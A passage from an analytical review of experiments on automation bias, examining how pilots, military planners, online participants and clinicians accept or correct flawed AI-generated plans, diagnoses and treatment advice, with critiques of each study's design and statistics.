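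The dispatchers broaden the evidence because they do a different job from pilots, but the combined sample is still small for measuring leverage. It has 57 people, an average of 19 per version. An experiment would need about 32 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 40% in the share of people who accept a bad plan.

### A menu with something missing

"Brittleness" in that paper's title means that a program works well until it meets a situation its designers did not allow for. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested whether a brittle program would affect military planners as one had affected pilots. Unlike the flight planner, their program proposed a set of options instead of a single plan.

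Weasel helps planners work out what an enemy might do. The planner enters what intelligence reports suggest about the enemy's forces, along with assumptions about the enemy's habits, such as whether it will defend every route by which an attacker could advance. The program then lists every arrangement of enemy units that fits. Planners pick a few, usually three to six, and test their own side's plans against them. Even experts sometimes overlook possibilities when they list the arrangements by hand, because it is hard to run through every combination while remembering all the constraints.

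Eighteen members of the US armed forces took part, five of them experts with at least six years of experience. Each worked on three scenarios. In the third, Weasel produced four possible enemy plans but left out plans in which the enemy defended every approach. Two evaluators with army experience scored each participant's set of enemy plans from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely.

Planners produced better sets overall with Weasel's help. Less experienced planners gained the most and, with help, scored about as well as the experts, whose scores did not change significantly. In the third scenario, where Weasel's own set scored very poorly, the participants' average was still slightly higher with its help than without, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

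Only one participant left out the fully defended option when working by hand, but more did so with Weasel's help, a problem the average conceals. The paper is inconsistent about how many omitted it with Weasel, giving three of the 18 in one sentence and referring to "the five who made the omission" in the next. Three of those five were experts.

If the working methods were spread evenly across the scenarios, 12 participants produced a set by hand for the third one, and one of them (8%) made the omission, compared with either 17% or 28% with Weasel's help. Weasel would then have raised the omission rate by about 8 or 19 percentage points, but the study is too small to distinguish either figure from zero. Still, experts account for three of the five omissions on the higher count, which is striking because they made up only five of the 18 participants and gained little from the program on average.

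Hayes and colleagues also varied when participants saw Weasel's list. With one method, participants wrote their own set first and then had to choose between it and Weasel's. With another, they wrote their own set first but could then revise it using Weasel's ideas. With the third, they saw Weasel's list before writing anything.

Earlier work on the flight planner had suggested that people are less likely to adopt a computer's mistake if they explore the problem themselves first. The Weasel experiment did not show this benefit, as four of the five users who repeated Weasel's omission had planned first. Two of the three methods began that way, so three or four of the five cases would be expected even if the order made no difference, and the result doesn't show that planning first does harm. With so few cases, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

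Those four also give reason to doubt that making a plan first protects people. Only one participant made the omission when planning by hand, so at least three of the four must have written down the missing option and then given it up after seeing a list without it. The either-or method might explain some of this, because a planner who preferred most of Weasel's set had to accept the gap along with the rest.

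### Plans written by a language model

The flight planner and Weasel searched through options using fixed rules. A large language model can write a plan for almost anything, in fluent prose that gives few clues to the plan's quality. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people recruited online handled such plans. The participants used a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model several generations behind current ones. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out step by step.

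The six tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The researchers chose three tasks for which the model's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. They therefore controlled how often errors appeared, but the model made the errors itself.

Half of the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in the plan before the assistant began, while the other half had to use the plan as written. The researchers also split each half into people who supervised the execution and could approve or correct each action, and people who only received the result. This produced four groups of about 60 people each. Participants earned a £0.05 bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

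| What the person could do | Average plan quality, from 1 to 5 | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| Supervise the execution | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Edit the plan and supervise the execution | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in correct results are small enough to be chance, but they combine opposite effects on different tasks. Being able to edit improved the currency plan but made four of the other five plans worse, including all three that were initially correct. For the alarm task, 89% to 95% of people who couldn't edit the plan got the correct result, compared with 75% to 82% of those who could. Letting approvers edit, usually seen as protection against bad drafts, can therefore also make good drafts worse.

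Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Of the people who just received the result, 3% to 6% got a suitable trip, compared with 22% to 23% of those who could step in.

### How often the flawed plans passed

After the planning stage, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. Among people who could not edit the plan, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and the group. The average was 87%, the same as for the three correct plans. Participants' trust therefore gave almost no indication of which plans were good.

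Some of that trust was more reasonable than it looks, because the researchers' question was about the outcome but their measure compared trust with the quality of the plan. They counted trust in the credit card plan as an error because the plan lacked a step, yet the assistant working alone still got the right result from it 78% of the time. Trust in the Japan plan counted as well placed because the plan was correct, even though the assistant working alone produced a suitable trip only 6% of the time.

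The currency task gives the clearest evidence of misplaced trust. The unedited plan never produced the right result, but 80% to 89% of people trusted it. The request was for two transactions, buying euros and selling dollars. The plan put both under one main step, and the assistant could perform only one action per main step, so it bought the euros but did not sell the dollars.

The plan looks complete to a reader who doesn't know that rule. The participants had learned the rule in a tutorial, and those who could edit had a button that split a step in two, but only 10% to 13% of them ended up with both transactions.

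The effort of editing can't explain much of this, because fixing the flaw took little work once a person knew what was wrong. Most people seem not to have noticed it. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

People who could edit the plans also reported lower confidence in them than people with no control did, and found the work more mentally demanding. Their lower confidence did not make them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

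The experiment shows that people rarely noticed when a plausible plan was wrong. A more capable model would write fewer bad plans, but approvers would not become better at recognising the rest. The experiment can't measure leverage or anchoring, because nobody planned without the assistant.

One natural remedy, letting people judge the finished work instead of the plan, can still leave defects unnoticed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that caused no obvious failure. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. They ran general checks that could not have exposed the particular fault, and some found evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it.

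In a smaller study that preceded the experiment, 12 people accepted plausible output without examining it thoroughly and only later recognised the lapse. The pilots who changed their minds in the debriefing did much the same. In both cases, people reached a better judgment only after they had stopped trying to finish the task.

### A bad plan compared with an incomplete menu

Hayes and colleagues suggest that a risky single plan may be more dangerous than an incomplete set of options. They note that planners' scores did not fall when Weasel's list had a gap, but the flight planner's poor route led some pilots to make a worse decision.

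The comparison favours menus less than it appears to. A pilot flies one route, so a bad choice has its full effect, whereas a planner submits several possible enemy actions, and the set can still score fairly well when one is missing. But planners use the set to test their own side's plans. If the enemy chooses the missing action, the plan has never been tested against what actually happens, and an average quality score barely reflects that risk.

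The approver also has to do different work to find each kind of flaw. In Case 3, the evidence against the computer's route was on the screen, and a pilot could find it by examining the route more closely. When an option is missing, the planner has nothing to examine and has to think of the option independently, which is the part of the job that Weasel was meant to make easier.

Flawed plans from language models can combine both difficulties. The credit card plan was a single proposal with a missing step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making approvers think harder. It seeded AI-written plans with missing, unnecessary, incorrect and misordered steps, but was not designed to compare how easily people detect each kind.

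Layton and colleagues proposed a menu of routes to remedy what they saw in Case 3. The program would display the best route of each kind, such as one on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have no single default and would have to look at the weather to choose. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that a displayed route was poor. The Weasel users who dropped an option they had already thought of behaved much as Layton and colleagues warned.

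Whether a menu helps depends on why the program's first proposal was bad. The flight planner proposed the eastern route because its default settings ruled out the better western one, which it found whenever a pilot allowed light turbulence and rain. A menu would have shown the pilot both routes. Weasel's list for the third scenario did not include the fully defended option, so showing planners everything the program had produced could not have given them that option.

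## Experiments in which clinicians receive AI diagnoses and treatment advice

Researchers can avoid endangering patients by studying how clinicians use AI on vignettes, which are short case descriptions with any images or test results needed. In the standard design, clinicians judge some cases with AI output and some without. Some of the output is wrong, either because the researchers inserted errors or because they used a working system that makes its own.

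A full design measures clinicians' accuracy without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Suppose clinicians get 60% of cases right alone, 85% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers accuracy by 15 points. Many experiments have no unaided group and report only the gap between correct and wrong advice. In this example that gap is 40 points, 25 of which come from the benefit of correct advice.

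Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran an early experiment of this incomplete kind with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant read eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, six correct and two wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

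Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses or to those of the other physicians. Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whatever its supposed source. Wrong advice came with two of the X-rays, and 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both. The researchers call these physicians susceptible, but nobody read the X-rays without advice, and some of the cases involved parts of the image where readers often miss disease, so some of these physicians would have been wrong anyway.

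*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar comparison with mammograms, in which even very experienced radiologists were far less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones. Experiments with an unaided baseline confirm that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below its unaided level. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised vignette study in which systematically biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not prevent this.

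### Tumour cells, two weeks apart

Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI for the pathology experiment described at the start. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other pathology staff member. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. All participants estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they saw the same images with the AI's estimate, its markings of the cells it had detected, and example images meant to explain its reasoning. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

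The AI helped on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The results are less favourable when judged by the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, a participant whose first estimate was on the other side of the threshold from the AI's moved to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake 29 times and created one 38 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results are compatible with the more favourable ones because a large correction from 80% to 60% doesn't affect whether the sample is sent for sequencing, while a small change from 24% to 27% does.

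The paper's 7% rate of automation bias comes from the 38 harmful moves. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and pathologists' estimates vary from one look to the next, so some participants would have crossed the threshold on a second look regardless of what the screen showed.

The same gap in the design affects the paper's headline figure for reliance, an average of 0.51. This is a normalised relative of the weight of advice:

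reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Unlike the weight of advice, this measure ignores the direction of the change. If a pathologist's first estimate is 30 and the AI's is 50, moving away from the AI to 25 still scores 0.17. A pathologist who ignored the AI and happened to write 36 the second time would score 0.3. The average would therefore be above zero even if nobody looked at the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues also cite 50% as the rational weight for well-meant, independent advice, so it is odd that they offer 0.51 as evidence of bias.

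### What the mixed model estimates

To test the pull statistically, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects model. It predicts each final estimate as

final = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate + personal offset

The model is "mixed" because it combines weights shared by all participants with a separate offset for each one, so that a person who always guesses high doesn't distort the weights. If a pathologist gives two images the same first estimate and the AI's figure is 10 points higher for one of them, the weight of 0.44 means the model predicts a final estimate 4.4 points higher for that image.

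Some of those 4.4 points may be due to pathologists re-examining the tissue, not to the AI's influence. The AI and the pathologist assess the same cells, so when the AI's figure is higher than the pathologist's first estimate, there is often more tumour than the pathologist thought. A second look would tend to raise the estimate even if the pathologist never saw the AI's figure.

This effect could be large. Suppose the images vary widely, the AI's errors are about as large as the pathologist's, and the pathologist's errors in the two rounds are unrelated. The AI's estimated weight would be close to 0.5 even if the pathologist had ignored it. People probably repeat many of their errors when they see the same image again, which makes the effect smaller, but we can't know by how much without an unaided second round. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that such weights are hard to interpret when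 person and adviser have the same information.

Better evidence that the AI influenced pathologists comes from the 234 estimates where it was further from the truth than the pathologist had been. Reassessing these cases without the AI would give pathologists little reason to move towards its figure, but that figure still had a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.64 for the first estimate. The AI's weight was 0.74 in the 297 cases where it was closer to the truth.

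### Time pressure and experience

The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent. Harmful moves across the threshold occurred in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as evidence that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but with only 19 cases on each side, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

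The evidence that reliance rose is firmer. The normalised measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown (p = 0.017), and the AI's weight in the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48. As in the student-grade experiment, some of this increase is reasonable. The participants' unaided estimates were worse under time pressure, so the AI's estimates deserved more weight.

Participants with more experience relied on the AI less. The study sorted people into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each band, or 0.18 from the lowest to the highest, though only two participants were in the lowest. Rosbach and colleagues accept that greater experience can protect people against bad advice but also lead them to disregard good advice. People who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because seeing its advice match their own judgment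 made them confident.

### A useless label and 60 patients

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors feedback after every case on whether the AI had been right, which the pathologists never received. They recruited 120 doctors through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept the 105 who passed the attention checks. The doctors imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

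The labels were meaningless, so 70% of patients who got the drug recovered whatever their label, compared with 20% of those who didn't. In a second experiment with 118 other doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

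| | Drug works equally well for everyone | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Changing the label shifted the chance of treatment by 34 percentage points in the first experiment and 42 in the second. These gaps combine two effects, since the labels made doctors more likely to treat one group and less likely to treat the other. The experiments can't separate these effects because no doctor treated patients without labels.

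Following the labels was sensible at first, since doctors knew nothing else about the patients. By the sixtieth patient they had evidence of their own, but less than that number suggests. The average doctor in the first experiment gave the drug to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones, so the margin of error on the difference between the groups' recovery rates is about 28 points. A doctor who initially trusted the AI could reasonably still have believed in the 18-point difference that the ratings show.

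The ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend. The average doctor left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, the same proportion as among treated patients. A rating of 47 is far from what that evidence supports. The AI accounts for the 20-point gap between the ratings for the two labels, but not for the whole mistake. Vinas and colleagues point out that people tend to credit useless treatments when most patients get better anyway.

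The label also affected what the doctors saw. They tried the drug less often on "less sensitive" patients and so observed fewer recoveries after treatment in that group. Doctors who gave these patients more doses rated the drug as more effective for them. Vinas and colleagues note that this correlation does not prove that the doses changed the ratings, since doctors who already believed in the drug would have used it more.

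In the first experiment, neither doctors' attitudes towards AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability made a detectable difference to how often they gave the drug. This fits Gaube's finding that radiologists who thought less of AI advice followed it anyway. The researchers did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and suspect that doctors assumed somebody had.

### Language models with seeded errors

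Unlike a system that outputs only a label, a language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

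Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. The flawed set had errors in only half of the cases, so if those errors did not affect the other cases, they lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points where they occurred. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop among those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

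Like Gaube's experiment, this trial lacks an unaided group, so the 28-point difference includes the help that the other group got from correct advice. The trial still shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to make physicians immune to incorrect advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests an additional safeguard with 72 similarly trained physicians.

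In another experiment, doctors answered before and after seeing a language model's response. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and that reading the model's reasoning did not help. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to almost 5,900, which is good evidence of an effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

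### Benefits and harms in the same experiment

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers medical questions with citations. In the experiment it ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight language model. Each of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer. CORA made enough errors that the researchers did not add any.

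Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they were wrong and CORA was right, and gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where CORA was wrong and they were right. They abandoned the other six right answers when CORA was also right, so wrong advice can't explain those changes.

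When the AI had a chance to correct a physician, it did so 64% of the time, and when it had a chance to mislead one, it did so 35% of the time. At these rates, the AI helps on balance until chances to mislead are about 1.8 times as common as chances to correct. In this study, chances to correct were far more common. An AI can therefore influence physicians considerably when it is wrong and still improve their decisions overall, provided it is right often enough when they are wrong.

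Citations appeared to affect both rates. Physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time when they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, and 34% of the time when they saw no support. They gave up right answers for wrong advice in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support, and in 2 of 25 when they did not. But the physicians rated the sources themselves, and those already persuaded by an answer might have been more likely to see support for it, even though the researchers asked them to judge the answer and its support separately.

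### Sound advice that clinicians leave unused

CORA's physicians stuck to a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the system could have corrected them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a larger missed opportunity. They randomly gave some of their 50 physicians GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in addition to the usual reference sources. Median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

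This result looks like the opposite of anchoring, possibly because the physicians had access to a chatbot rather than a proposed diagnosis on the screen. Those who asked GPT-4 a narrow question may never have seen the diagnosis it would have given for the whole case. Gaube's participants were shown a suggested diagnosis for every X-ray, whether they wanted one or not.

GPT-4 was more useful for deciding what to do next. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher, but they also took longer. Medical Economics describes a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine attributes this partly to experts' habit of overriding algorithms even after learning that the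 algorithms are more accurate.

### Recommendations on how to treat sepsis

Experts often agree on a diagnosis but disagree on the treatment, so a proposal can have more influence on the treatment decision. For example, doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to choose how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The best doses for an individual patient are unknown.

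Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 US critical care physicians on this choice. Their AI finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but its advantage was significantly smaller in some kinds of complex case. The researchers therefore built the experiment around six complex cases.

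Each physician judged four to six of the cases, one of them without AI, and chose from 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours. Five specialists had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's output, and the researchers called the top-rated plans optimal. They randomly assigned physicians to one of three kinds of advice.

| What the AI showed | Physicians who chose an optimal plan | Expected result if they had always followed the advice |
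|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The experiment measures the AI's influence unusually directly because it compares how often physicians chose the same plan with and without the AI's recommendation. The recommendation raised the share who chose the plan from 8.0% to 26.8%, an increase of 18.8 percentage points. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

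Even so, physicians who saw a single recommendation made good decisions far more often than they would have by following it. They also did better than unaided physicians, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the result to what they call advice adaptation. When the recommendation was poor, more physicians (38.8%, up from 25.5%; p = 0.09) chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors. These neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away.

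The researchers believe the recommendation made physicians reconsider the case and improve on it. But the improvement may have been luck. In the cases with poor advice, the good plans tended to be next to the AI's recommendation, so a physician who moved part of the way toward it, with no insight into its quality, would often have landed on a good plan. With only six cases, the position of the good plans matters a great deal, and a new set with the good plans further from the recommendation could give a different result.

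The options to consider raised the share of physicians choosing a listed plan from 15.6% to 38.5% without improving decisions. They resemble the menu of routes that Layton and colleagues proposed for pilots. Several participants disliked getting conflicting suggestions with similar confidence. When the AI listed good treatments as options to avoid, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

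Slanted advice can introduce a bias that the approvers did not have. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Their decisions showed no racial bias without advice, but both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-Americans when they received recommendations from a biased algorithm.

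### Doses on a simulated ward

Researchers can measure influence on a dose more finely than influence on a choice between plans, because a dose is a number. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe for sepsis patients. Seeing an AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and seeing what other doctors had prescribed shifted them by 70. Only the AI's effect was statistically significant, but the two shifts are close enough to suggest that much of the influence comes from seeing any dose, whoever proposed it.

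*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that doctors catch dangerous advice. In the study, 38 intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the physician prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses, saw the AI's recommendation and prescribed again. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They had invented the six recommendations and made two of them unsafe.

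Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. The figure rises to 92% if it includes requests for a second opinion, which would probably have stopped the dose too. They also stopped 29% of the safe doses. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues warn may have made them easier to catch than a real system's errors.

A physician could refuse to let the AI give a dangerous dose and still move their own prescription toward it. Physicians changed their prescription after seeing the AI's in 46% of cases, and their weight of advice (the fraction of the distance they moved toward the AI's dose) did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Vasopressor doses shifted more after unsafe advice, which was further from what physicians would normally prescribe. Those who moved most tended to ask for a second opinion, so on a real ward a colleague might have reversed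 the change.

Eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the physicians, provided limited evidence of how they checked the advice. These physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when the dose was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out what was wrong.

### What vignettes leave out

The simulated ward included colleagues, which written cases usually lack. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior ones in 28%. Colleagues can also encourage unsafe decisions. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse, following a script, urged the physician to let the AI's dose go ahead, and two of the 38 physicians, both junior, agreed after first refusing.

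Clinicians in these experiments don't risk a lawsuit, but a hospital doctor may have to answer for harm caused by following bad advice or overriding good advice. Rosbach and colleagues describe the law on liability for machine errors as unresolved, and it is hard to predict which worry would influence doctors more. The experiments also can't reproduce the pressure of a full caseload. A ten-second countdown limits the time for one image, but the pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of samples still waiting.

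Researchers also make errors common so that they can measure the response with few participants. The advice was wrong for a quarter of Gaube's X-rays, and half of the recommendations in the flawed arm of the ChatGPT trial had errors. Frequent errors give users a reason to stay alert. A tool that fails once in a hundred cases has fewer chances to cause harm, but its users have less reason to expect an error.

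Doctors on a ward see what happens after they make a decision, but most vignettes end when the clinician answers. The plans in Sivaraman's experiment covered four hours, after which a real patient's blood pressure would show whether the treatment was working. Seeing that result could undo much of the effect of a bad proposal. But the doctors in the fictitious-treatment experiments saw the result of every decision, and after 60 patients they still rated a useless drug as more effective for the patients the AI had picked out.

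## Experiments that vary whether the AI or the person goes first

Most of the clinical experiments show that AI advice influenced people, but not why. Varying the order helps explain why, because the advice is equally informative whether people see it at once (AI-first) or only after giving their own answer (person-first).

### A first answer can be an anchor too

A difference between the groups could still come from staying too close to the AI's figure, from reluctance to abandon one's own first answer, or from both. Suppose two pathologists would each estimate 20% tumour cells unaided, and the AI's figure is 32%. If the pathologists and the AI are equally reliable, the best answer is the average, 26%. One pathologist sees the AI's figure first, stays too close to it and records 28%. The other writes down 20% first, is reluctant to abandon it and ends at 23%. The first pathologist's error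 accounts for two of the five points between them and the second's for the other three, but an experimenter who sees only the 28% and the 23% can't tell how much each cause contributed.

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may well become attached to their answers, because studies of advice have repeatedly found that people give their own opinion too much weight. Checking both groups' answers against the correct ones helps show whether this happened. If the AI-first group is less accurate, seeing the advice early probably made its answers worse, but if the person-first group is less accurate, people probably held on to their first answers too tightly.

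Advice can have less influence when people see it before making their own estimate than when they see it afterward. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the two orders in five studies. People who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. For example, a pathologist who first sees an advised estimate of 32% might feel obliged to correct it to 29%, while a colleague who first estimates 20%, with little confidence, might adopt the 32% outright. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who answered first were also more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, though both orders were better than having no advice.

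### Forty X-rays of dogs

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI's output showed a percentage confidence that each finding was present, with a red flag at 60% or above. In the one-step workflow, 11 radiologists saw this output alongside the X-ray. In the two-step workflow, the other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them.

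The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 experts who had previously read the image reported it. They favoured images on which those experts disagreed.

| | AI first | Person first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Flagged critical findings that they reported | 67% | 65% |
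| Flagged non-critical findings that they reported | 76% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that they reported | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |

The difference in overall agreement is statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.04) but hard to interpret, because the AI flagged only 11% of the possible findings. A radiologist who reported nothing would have agreed with it 89% of the time. Agreement on the flagged findings is more informative, and the gap there was six points, with weaker statistical support (one-sided p = 0.07).

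The provisional answers also provide a rough baseline for what radiologists reported without AI. Before seeing the AI's output, the person-first group reported about 61% of roughly 1,160 flagged findings. After seeing it, they added 47 more, which raised the share to about 65%. The AI-first group reported 71%. If the two small groups were otherwise alike, seeing the AI's output raised the chance of reporting a flagged finding by about 4 percentage points when it came second and about 10 when it came first.

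The red flags allowed a neater test, because findings at 59% and 60% confidence have almost the same evidence behind them but only those at 60% are flagged. At that threshold, radiologists' chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the person-first group (p < 0.01 for the difference). The person-first group rarely revised anything, so much of its jump probably occurred because findings just above the threshold happened to be easier to see on the X-rays. The extra 13 points in the AI-first group are better evidence of anchoring, because the flag added almost no information to the confidence figure beside it.

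### How rarely the radiologists changed their minds

The person-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 provisional answers. Even when a provisional answer conflicted with the AI, the radiologists revised it about 5% of the time.

The person-first group would have been more accurate if they had revised their answers more often. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings and were 4 points less accurate than the AI's, which were 94% accurate. Each finding is either present or absent, so when a radiologist and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The AI must therefore have been right and the radiologist wrong on about 7.5% of all findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%, so the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of disagreements. The same calculation for the AI-first group gives 6% and 3%. Both groups deferred to the AI less than its accuracy warranted, especially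 the person-first group.

The radiologists may have had a good reason not to defer to the AI. It was more accurate only because it raised fewer false alarms, and it missed 18% of the findings that were present, slightly more than either group did. Someone who worries more about missing a disease than about raising a false alarm has less to gain from deferring. Two-thirds of the revisions added a finding that the AI had flagged, which fits that explanation.

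Differences in time spent don't easily explain the gap between the groups, since both averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individual speeds varied widely. Radiologists in the AI-first group were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that these radiologists may have considered its output more seriously.

More influence from the AI did not always lead to better decisions. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, when the AI was right, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time and the person-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group was right 62% of the time and the person-first group 66%. These differences are small for a study of 19 people, but they fit the pattern Collins described, in which whatever makes people follow good advice also makes them follow bad advice.

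The order hardly mattered for critical findings, which need immediate care. The researchers suspect that radiologists put more effort into these findings. They analyzed critical findings separately only after seeing the main results, so the pattern is tentative and needs testing in another experiment.

Earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, one found that people made slightly better predictions when they answered first, another found that order had no effect, and a third found that answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) still describes the effect of order as unclear.

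### Mammograms with altered ratings

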